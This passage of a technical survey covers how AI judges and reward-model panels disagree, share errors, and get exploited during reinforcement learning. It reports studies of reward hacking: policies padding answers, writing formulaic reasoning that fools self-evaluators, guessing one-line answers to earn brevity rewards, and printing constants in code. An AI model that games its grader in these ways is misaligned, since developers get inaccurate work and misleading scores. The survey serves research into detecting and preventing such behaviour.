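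When an automatic check conflicts with another grader, the check isn't always right. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), an AI judge and test scripts graded work by coding agents. Human annotators reviewed all 371 cases where the two disagreed and 86 cases where they agreed, a tenth of all agreements, which implies a disagreement rate of about 30%. The annotators sided with the judge in about 365 of the 371. They were confirming or rejecting the judge's verdict, which may have biased them toward it, but the margin is very large.

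Norman and colleagues' results suggest that human preference and correctness are partly separate criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.875 with the correctness labels on JudgeBench, but only 0.489 with the human preferences on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on preferences and twentieth on correctness. The two sets also differ in their questions and treatment of ties, so the gap isn't due only to what the labels measure. Still, a developer who picks a judge because it matches human preferences could choose one that recognizes correct answers poorly.

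### How much of the disagreement is noise

*MÖVE* gives the clearest evidence on why AI judges disagree. If the other two judges were as variable as GPT-4o Mini, random variation would account for only about 6% to 18% of the variance between the judges' scores, and lasting differences in strictness or criteria would account for the rest.

In Yagubyan's data, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from repeated scoring of the same answer. But nearly all the answers were good, averaging 9.3 or 9.4 out of 10, so there was little variation in quality. The same amount of noise would be a much smaller share of the variance if the answers had ranged from terrible to excellent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a reliability statistic can reflect the answers in the test while appearing to describe the judge. Taking each judge's majority verdict should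 remove most of the noise, yet the two judges still differed on 7 of the 29 questions.

Noise can dominate a human rater's single score but matter less than the rater's lasting tastes once many scores are averaged. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the published figures imply that raters' tastes for particular systems had a variance of about 0.07. The unexplained remainder, which mixes noise with reactions to particular outputs, had a variance of 0.64. Averaging over the 290 outputs from each system reduces the remainder's variance to about 0.002 but leaves the variance from taste at 0.07. Likewise, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that collecting more test items doesn't reduce the error that comes from AI judges favoring different systems. Training also averages over many answers, so a policy is likely to respond more to lasting tastes than to noise.

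Some disagreements have no correct resolution. *ReviewScore* (2025) examined why models and people disagreed about whether points in peer reviews were misinformed. For factual claims, 36% of the disagreements arose because the claim involved a value judgment or lacked a supporting reason. In about half, the model misunderstood, reasoned badly, or sided with a minority of the human annotators. For questions and arguments, these model errors and minority views accounted for nearly all the disagreements. The share due to different criteria depends heavily on the task, so a single figure for all graders would be misleading.

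### Nine judges, about two votes

When graders disagree, at least one is wrong or they have different standards, but errors they share are harder to see. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured these shared errors using questions with 100 human labels each. In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli split the questions into thirds by how much people agreed on them and sampled equally from each third, for 1,000 questions in total. The label that most people chose counted as correct.

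The panel had nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the questions. Kohli scored every answer as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between the scores of each pair of models. The average correlation (φ) across all 36 pairs was 0.391.

The *effective number of judges* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges it is

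k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey statistics, where an average of correlated measurements is less precise than an average of the same number of independent ones. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their average correlation, φ, is 0, and as one if it is 1. Here φ is 0.391, so they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. With the same average correlation, five judges would count as 1.95, and no number of judges could count as more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

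The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel in which each model kept its own error rates but voted independently, allowing for some questions being harder than others. That panel was right about 94% of the time. The results were similar on two other sets of language questions and on RewardBench.

| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
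|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Using models from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or estimating each model's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Removing a judge improved accuracy in six of nine cases.

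Human annotators seemed more independent. Kohli drew ten human labels per question and got an effective number of 5.79 on the main set, and 4.78 and 4.03 on the other two sets of language questions. By the same formula, nine people would count as about 5.5 on the main set, compared with 2.18 for the models. But this comparison favors people, because Kohli treated annotators as interchangeable, which hides any habits that individuals carry from one question to the next. Kohli also treated the majority's choice as the correct label, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

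The same choice affects the models' results. In over half of the errors that all nine models made on the main set, they called a pair of sentences contradictory when most people disagreed. The models may have been applying a different definition of contradiction, in which case some of their shared errors reflect that definition rather than mistakes. That can't fully explain the correlation, which was even higher on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a vote. All four tasks involve choosing from two or three options, so judges might be more or less correlated when they score long answers or code. Newer models may also behave differently.

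### What a unanimous verdict is worth

The nine models gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main set, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time when unanimous. Agreement among the nine models was about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges. Suppose two such judges are each right 68% of the time and split their errors evenly between the two wrong labels. They both give the right label with probability 0.68², or 46.2%, and the same wrong label with probability 2 × 0.16², or 5.1%. When they agree, they are therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the nine models.

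Agreement among graders is still some evidence that they are right. When Kohli's models disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) found a similar pattern with three AI judges comparing grammar corrections. On pairs where human annotators reached a consensus, unanimous verdicts matched it 77.4% of the time and split verdicts 57.9%. Keeping only the unanimous verdicts makes training data cleaner but leaves in the errors that all the judges share, which a policy can learn to exploit.

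Agreement between graders is stronger evidence when they are likely to fail in different ways. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of judges that check facts without consulting a source, and warns that all the judges can miss the same false claim. Its method sends high-risk approvals to a separate check against evidence. In *SWE-Cycle*, where one grader was a language model and the other a set of test scripts, annotators confirmed 85 of the 86 agreements they reviewed. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with Kohli's panel, but a script that runs the code is unlikely to share a language model's misreading of it.

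## Training against a panel of similar judges

Kohli's nine judges made many of the same mistakes on a fixed set of questions. Shared mistakes matter more in training, because the policy writes its own answers and each update favors the highest-scoring ones, even when a high score is a judging error. Developers hope that a panel will limit this, since the other judges should mark down an answer that exploits one judge's error.

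Suppose every judge has the same job, rating the quality of a diagnosis, and the judges differ only in their errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each score into parts:

score = true quality + shared error + the judge's own error.

If the shared error has variance c and the judges' own errors are independent with variance u, the average of J judges has an error variance of c + u/J. Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the effective number of judges has a ceiling. With c = 0.4 and u = 0.6, the variance is 1 for one judge and 0.47 for nine, and it stays above 0.4 however many judges are added.

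Picking the best-scoring of many answers makes these errors worse, because the panel tends to overrate the winner. If extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the panel overrates the winner by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the panel's error variance and K is the number of answers. For eight answers and the variances above, this limit is 2.0 for one judge, 1.4 for nine and 1.3 for an unlimited panel.

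### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the judges' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between judges. Under the third, an answer loses reward when the judges disagree.

The table applies these rules to four invented answers about the kidney stone. Three judges score each answer out of 10, and the penalty is half the variance.

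| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer that all three judge correctly | 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| An invented reference that fools one judge | 6 | 10, 6, 6 | 7.3 | 6 | 5.6 |
| An excellent answer that one judge misreads | 9 | 9, 9, 5 | 7.7 | 5 | 5.9 |
| False certainty that impresses all three | 4 | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

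The mean reduces the effect of the first judge's error but still ranks the answer with the invented reference above the sound answer. The minimum and the penalty put these two in the right order but rank the excellent answer below the sound one. All three rules put the worst answer first. Its scores are the same as those of an answer that deserves a 9, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from the shared error leaves every score unchanged.

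The cautious rules can also distort stated probabilities. Taking the minimum of two proper scores did so in the earlier example, and a variance penalty can too.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment, labelling the training data and scoring the final answers. In some runs the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When the reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance between scores prevented reward hacking, but taking the mean did not if the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but only a twentieth as large as the one a single reward model needed.

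This design left out biased labels, an important source of shared error. The gold model both defined the truth and supplied the labels, so the labels contained random mistakes but no consistent bias that all five reward models could learn.

### Helping or herding?

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human annotations. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, again changing only the seed, to get 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing articles without contradicting them.

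The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often preferred different answers among a policy's outputs. On the first two tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same answers.

Panels worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues built panels of five reward models and used the mean score to choose among several summaries of each Reddit post. With the largest reward models, the chosen summary beat one from the starting model 90% of the time if the panel's members had different pretraining runs, and 87.3% of the time if they shared one. The average for a single reward model was 85.3%. An even larger reward model decided which summary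 was better. Because that model was trained on the same preferences, the team also used a separate language model as a judge, which revealed more reward hacking in the trained policies.

The aggregation rule made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse. The minimum also has a problem with reward models that learn from comparisons. These models learn only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so each can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. If one model's constant is far below the others, its score is always the minimum and the panel is effectively a single judge. Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training objective to pull the scores towards zero, so that the models could no longer add arbitrary constants.

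Even the more varied panels did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking, because every member rewarded them. After training, the assistant used lists in about half its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data did. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. The policy trained to avoid contradicting its source wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the risk of errors but also told the reader less.

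Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that panels tend to disagree about close calls that resemble their training data. On answers far from that data, the members can all make the same wrong guess, and training moves the policy toward such answers.

Later comparisons also found little difference between the rules for combining scores. Afrin and Shihab had five judge models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time. The minimum, a variance penalty and weights based on the judges' correlated errors each reached 10.8%, too small a difference to count as an improvement. A perfect judge would have reached only about 37%, because the small model that wrote the answers often produced no correct one. The panel of five did beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points, and it overrated its choices less.

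In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) merged specialized parts of a reward model into one network instead of combining separate scores. Policies trained on the merged model generally got higher gold scores than those trained on panels of four, whichever of the three rules combined the panel's scores. But the gold score still fell after its peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so this test can't reveal a bias in that data.

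### A crowd of evaluators

The judges in those panels differed mainly in their random seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried a panel of models from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on school mathematics without giving the evaluator the correct answers. The evaluator read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

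At first the policy graded its own solutions. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a version trained on the answer key. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or claiming that it was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned empty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

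Averaging logarithms should have made the panel fairly strict. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average reward is −1.16. If all four give it 50%, the average is −0.69, so one firm objection lowers the reward more than doubt from all four. The collapse happened despite this penalty, as one would expect if few evaluators objected.

### Dropping the answers that judges dispute

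In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues used disagreement in another way. When they trained policies against five judges separately, the best policy scored 0.339 on HealthBench. They first tried training a policy on the average of two judges' ratings, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1. It scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 of the policies trained with each of these judges alone.

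They then excluded the answers on which the two judges disagreed most. They measured disagreement as the gap between the two ratings divided by the largest possible gap. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 4.5 and 2.5 give 2/4, or 0.5. If disagreement was above a threshold of 0.30, they replaced the answer's reward with the mean reward of the answers kept in its group. This gave the disputed answer an advantage of zero, so the update neither encouraged nor discouraged it. The procedure excluded about 5% of answers and raised the score to 0.347.

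The second mechanism gives more weight to a judge whose ratings have lower variance. A judge model assigns a probability to each digit from 1 to 5 before it outputs one. The usual method keeps only that digit, but Liu and colleagues used the probabilities to calculate the mean rating and its variance V, then weighted the judge by 1/(1 + V). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 4 and the other splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The first has a mean of 4, a variance of 0 and a weight of 1, while the second has a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5, and dividing it by 5 gives a reward of 0.73.

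Gemini doesn't provide these probabilities, so the team paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini for this part. GPT-4o-mini also did the final scoring on HealthBench. Because it had helped train the policies it was grading, the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, rescore some of the answers.

| Judges used in training | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 0.296 | 0.285 |
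| DeepSeek alone | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weighting | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, average with dropping | 0.295 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both mechanisms | 0.364 | 0.355 |

Combining both mechanisms ranked first under either scorer. The evidence for using dropping alone is much weaker. It beat the best single judge by only 0.008 with the first pair, and it fell behind DeepSeek alone when GLM was the scorer. With the second pair, it did worse than either judge alone.

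The results also varied unevenly with the threshold. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek panel scored 0.314 with no dropping, 0.273 when it dropped 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5% and 0.301 at 9%. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would hurt and 5% would help, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The team also chose the best variant's threshold on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where the variant scored 0.362.

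GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions with an answer key, so scoring it doesn't require an AI judge. Over five training runs, models trained against the best panel averaged 41.2% and those trained against the best single judge averaged 40.6%, which is not a significant difference.

Dropping an answer that the judges disagree on is milder than using its lowest score. In one case, a rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden, but the policy generated an argument that it could be. GPT-4o-mini scored this answer 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. Using the lower score would have discouraged the answer, whereas dropping it had no effect on the policy. Liu and colleagues warn that this filter could discard cases where only one judge detects a safety problem.

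In four later runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, the filter excluded about a quarter of the answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so the filter was removing the effects of a lasting difference in strictness. Neither mechanism can remove an error that leads both judges to give the same confident rating.

### Truth or a common error

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze the best case for panels in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove that if the reward models' errors average to zero, training on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training on a perfect reward, with a gap that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. They leave lasting biases for future work. If the models share an error, their average approaches the true quality plus that error, and the policy approaches whatever this sum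 rewards.

When several judges score a stated probability with equally weighted Brier scores, the best report is the average of their references. Suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance of a stone. Each judge's reference is 10 points too high because of a shared habit, and also has an independent error of typically about 15 points. The best report is then typically about 15 points from 80% with one judge, about 5 points from 80% with nine, and 80% with a very large panel. Without the shared habit, a very large panel would bring the report to the truthful 70%. Adding judges makes the report more predictable in both cases, but brings it to the truthful value only when the judges don't share the habit.

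The same thing can happen when the policy chooses between two texts. Suppose it is equally likely to write "probably a stone, about 70%" or "this is a stone". The first is worth 1 point more, but every judge overrates the second by 2 points. If training reweights the answers as in the earlier sycophancy example, again with β = 1, the policy will write the second answer 73% of the time, however many judges share the error. With accurate judges, it would write that answer 27% of the time.

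Two judges can make the same kinds of errors even when one is much better than the other. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They counted the rubric points the judge awarded but three frontier models from different developers all rejected. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of each type were nearly identical. Both judges gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for claims the answer only implied, and for text on roughly the right topic. A panel of the two could still disagree about particular answers, but a policy that learned to write answers with these flaws would often satisfy both.

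Judges that use the same rubric can make the same errors because of it, and adding more such judges wouldn't fix this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. In the medical experiment, according to Gupta and Joshi, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less concise and less factually correct.

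Liu and colleagues' results include a similar case. On HealthBench questions about definite emergencies, the policies trained against each of the five single judges and against the two panels with dropping all scored lower than the untrained model. The panels did better overall but still shared this weakness.

Testing a policy with a judge from outside the panel helps only if that judge has different weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a small policy could learn to write answers that stronger judges also overrated. Afrin and Shihab show that if a developer treats the outside judge's scores as the truth, that judge's random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. They also compared two possible outside judges, whose scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the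 choice of judge could considerably change how good an answer appears.

A small number of known answers may be more useful than another judge. Rentschler and Roberts returned to their single self-evaluator and put the correct answer in its instructions for some of the training problems. When they did this for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable during the long training that had previously ended in collapse, and at 1% it declined only slightly. These were school problems with short numerical answers, which are much easier to supply than a reliable verdict on a diagnosis.

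## Training on a correctness check combined with other rewards

The judges in those panels were all assessing the same thing, so they could disagree only if at least one made a mistake. A correctness check and a brevity bonus can conflict even when both are scored correctly, because they measure different things. In the kidney-stone case, a long answer may be more likely to name the right diagnosis, but a one-line guess is certain to earn the brevity bonus. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li and colleagues show how training on two such rewards can lead a model to abandon correctness.

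### A hard reward and an easy one

Their model has one prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. The first reward is for a correct answer, and the second is an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity. The policy can aim for correctness, aim for brevity or do neither. The table gives the probability of each result.

| | Correct and brief | Brief only | Correct only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
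| Aim for brevity | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Aim for correctness | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The *compatibility* of the rewards, η, is the chance of earning both at once. The *success rate*, ρ, is the chance that an attempt at correctness succeeds in the remaining cases.

The combined reward is f(1,0) for an answer that is correct but long, f(0,1) for one that is brief but wrong, and so on. Li and colleagues call a rule *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards doesn't change the combined reward, so that f(1,0) = f(0,1), as with a plain average.

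Both aims earn f(1,1) with the same probability, η, so that part cancels when we compare them. Otherwise, aiming for brevity always earns f(0,1), which equals f(1,0). Aiming for correctness earns f(1,0) with probability ρ and f(0,0) with probability 1 − ρ. Aiming for brevity therefore has the higher expected reward, by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. A model can be certain that its answer is short but not that it is right, so any symmetric rule that rewards a single success favors being short.

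Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, and the developer averages the rewards. Aiming for brevity earns 0.55 on average, and aiming for correctness earns 0.505. Switching from correctness to brevity therefore raises the policy's average reward by 0.045 but lowers its accuracy from 91% to 10%. If the developer actually values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the policy's answers have an average value of 0.83 when it aims for correctness and 0.19 when it aims for brevity.

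A developer who really valued correctness and brevity equally would have no complaint. Li and colleagues use the term *multi-reward hacking* only when some other policy has a higher true reward than the policy with the highest combined reward. In this model, that happens when ρ times the true value of correctness exceeds the true value of brevity.

### Where training leads

*Multi-Reward Hacking* proves (Theorem 1) that under GRPO the policy ends up aiming for brevity with a probability approaching 1, whatever it did at the start. The rule must be symmetric, and it must give a higher reward for one success than for none and at least as high a reward for two as for one. Both η and ρ must be below 1. The proof replaces each random update with its average, which removes the randomness in which answers the policy writes. The result still holds if GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the group's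 rewards.

The decline in true reward can come late. In one calculation with η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the policy starts by aiming for correctness 45% of the time and brevity 5%. It first shifts towards correctness, and the true reward rises. Brevity then takes over, but it needs about 10,000 updates to reach 99%, or about a million with some other values. The theorem therefore gives the direction of training, but not the result of a run of ordinary length.

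### The experiments

Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, combining a correctness check with either a reward for answers under 200 tokens or a reward for negative final answers, which imitates a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so the second reward was almost incompatible with the correctness check.

The table shows the results for the larger model, Qwen3-4B. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

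| Training reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Mean length in tokens | Solved, with negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Average | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Average, not divided by the spread | 21.2% | 9 | 3.9% | 100% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
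| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Constraint on the auxiliary reward | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 91.9% |
| Each reward standardized separately | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Gate on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

With the averaged brevity reward, the policy learned to write only a guess in an answer box. It still beat the starting model, probably because answers were limited to 512 tokens and the starting model often reached that limit before finishing.

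The guessing policy earned a higher averaged reward than the policy trained on correctness alone. On single attempts, the guessing policy was right 20.7% of the time and always brief, for an average reward of 0.60. The policy trained on correctness alone was right 50.3% of the time and brief 19.9% of the time, for an average reward of 0.35.

The programming results were similar. In one setting, the auxiliary reward was for programs that finished within 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B solved 59.3% of new problems when trained on correctness alone, 35.0% with the average and 59.5% with the gate, which also cut the mean running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds. In the other setting, the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met. The share of problems solved was then 10.8% with the average and 58.5% with the gate. In one example from the smaller model, the policy trained on the average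 printed a constant without reading the input, while the gated policy replaced a slow nested loop with a single pass through the data.

### Why a small weight may not help

A developer who cares mostly about correctness would give brevity a small weight. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the guessing policy no longer has the higher reward. It was right 20.0% of the time and always brief, so it earned 0.28, whereas the policy trained on correctness alone would have earned 0.47. An agent that maximized this reward would not have adopted the guessing policy, so the problem lies in how training used the reward.

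The cause is probably GRPO's division by the spread. Suppose none of the eight answers in a group is correct and two are brief. If brevity has a weight of w, two answers earn w and six earn 0. The mean is w/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.433w, so each brief answer has an advantage of

(w − w/4) / 0.433w = 1.73.

The weight cancels, so the brief answers get the same advantage whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. Without the division, their advantage would be 0.75w.

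Now suppose one of the six long answers is correct and earns 0.9, while w is 0.1. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.62 and the brief wrong ones have −0.13. A small weight therefore works on problems the policy sometimes solves, but not on those it almost never solves. In the model with η at 0, an ideal agent aims for correctness as long as the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the correctness weight is below ρ. With GRPO, the limit is higher when ρ is 0.9, and any auxiliary weight smaller than the correctness weight is safe. When ρ is 0.3 and the policy starts out mostly aiming for brevity, even a weight of a thousandth is too large.

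Training data usually mixes easy and hard problems, so a safe weight is hard to choose in advance. With the negative-answer reward, a weight of 0.1 did not harm Qwen3-4B but made the smaller Qwen3-1.7B collapse. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and 2–3% of them correct, compared with 31% when training on correctness alone. They didn't test a small weight without the division, though in theory that combination should do better.

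The minimum rule gives no reward for a brief wrong answer, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it, but training on it still failed. The policy trained on it was both correct and brief 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the gated policy, which would have scored higher even under the minimum rule. Guessing may be the quickest way to start getting reward under this rule. Once a policy writes only nine-token answers, training can't reinforce short calculations that would score higher, because the policy never produces them.

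Under the constrained rule, the weight on the auxiliary reward rose while fewer than half of the answers earned it and fell when more than half did. The weight reached zero within about 20 steps after the share of answers earning the reward passed half. The rest of training rewarded only correctness, but the brevity-trained policy never recovered. The negative-answer version is a poor test of constraints because it required half of all answers to be negative when about 5% should be.

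A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues added a weak penalty to the average, the policy still collapsed, and with a strong penalty it hardly learned anything.

### Paying other rewards only for correct answers

The gate in the table combines the correctness reward, P, and the auxiliary reward, A, into

P(1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 1, as in the main experiments, a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct brief one earns 1. A wrong answer always has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage can never be positive. Theorem 2 states that GRPO then ends up aiming for correctness from any starting point and for any positive λ, provided that η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

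This guarantee depends on the model's assumption that aiming for correctness produces brief correct answers as often as aiming for brevity does. Suppose instead that a long answer about the patient's pain has a 90% chance of being right and a brief one has a 50% chance. With λ at 1, the long answer earns 0.45 on average and the brief one earns 0.50, so the gated reward is higher for the less accurate answer. This may partly explain why the gated policy solved 5 percentage points fewer problems than the one trained on correctness alone. In theory, a smaller λ should reduce the loss. But when Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% with no clear trend.

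In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues had already tested a similar gate with a much looser limit of 4,000 tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
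| For short correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The ungated sum did only modest harm here, as one would expect if most correct solutions can fit within 4,000 tokens. The gate improved accuracy but let more answers run long. The test has only 30 problems, so gains of a few points are weak evidence by themselves. Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. With the gate, changing the weight had a steadier effect.

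A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent that was rewarded for citing evidence and avoiding wasted searches. A plain sum failed because the agent could get these rewards for wrong answers. The fix was to multiply them by F × sigmoid(F), where F measures how closely the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1. An answer with F at 0 gets none of the extra reward, one with F at 0.5 gets 31%, and a perfect match gets 73%.

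When every answer in a group is wrong, a strict gate gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Only in this case, *VeriGate* (2026) uses another model's scores for the individual reasoning steps. Training then again rewards some wrong answers over others, so those scores have to be hard to exploit.

### Choosing the anchor

Li and colleagues call the reward that controls the gate the *anchor*. Developers often know which reward to use as the anchor, but the team also proposes a way to choose it automatically. They train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how unlikely the copy's new answers are under the starting model. The reward whose copy has drifted least becomes the anchor. They reason that the starting model almost never takes shortcuts, such as always giving the same negative number.

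The method chose correctness as the anchor in every setting. Copies trained on auxiliary rewards drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far per token as those trained on correctness. The method measures drift on each copy's own answers. When drift was measured on the starting model's answers instead, Qwen3-4B appeared to drift less when trained on brevity than on correctness, which would have led the method to choose the wrong anchor.

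A reward can cause little drift and still be unsound, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A bonus for sounding confident might barely change a model that already sounds confident, so the bonus could become the anchor.

### How far the evidence goes

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were artificial, and some were deliberately absurd. For example, no developer would intentionally reward negative numbers, though a faulty grader might. The theorems cover only two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, whereas a rubric judge or reward model gives finer scores. Li and colleagues also tested three rewards at once, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy was 1.8% with the average and 45.2% with the gate, compared with 50.3% when trained on correctness alone.

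The collapse was less consistent in other models. When the team trained two Llama models with a brevity reward, accuracy stayed between 55% and 62% under some of the rival rules, because the policies learned to reason within the 128-token limit. The gated policies did slightly better, at 66% and 63%, but were still well below the 77% from correctness alone. On the larger Qwen3-30B, accuracy collapsed early when correctness was averaged with the brevity reward, then recovered and ended at 57.9%, compared with 66.3% for the gate. With the negative-answer reward, the same model kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 4.4%, a failure that would not have appeared if training had stopped earlier.

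*Multi-Reward Hacking* also assumes that correctness is the harder reward to earn. *SAW* (2026), which adjusts the reward weights during training, describes a tool-use task where the correctness reward levels off quickly while the format reward is still changing.

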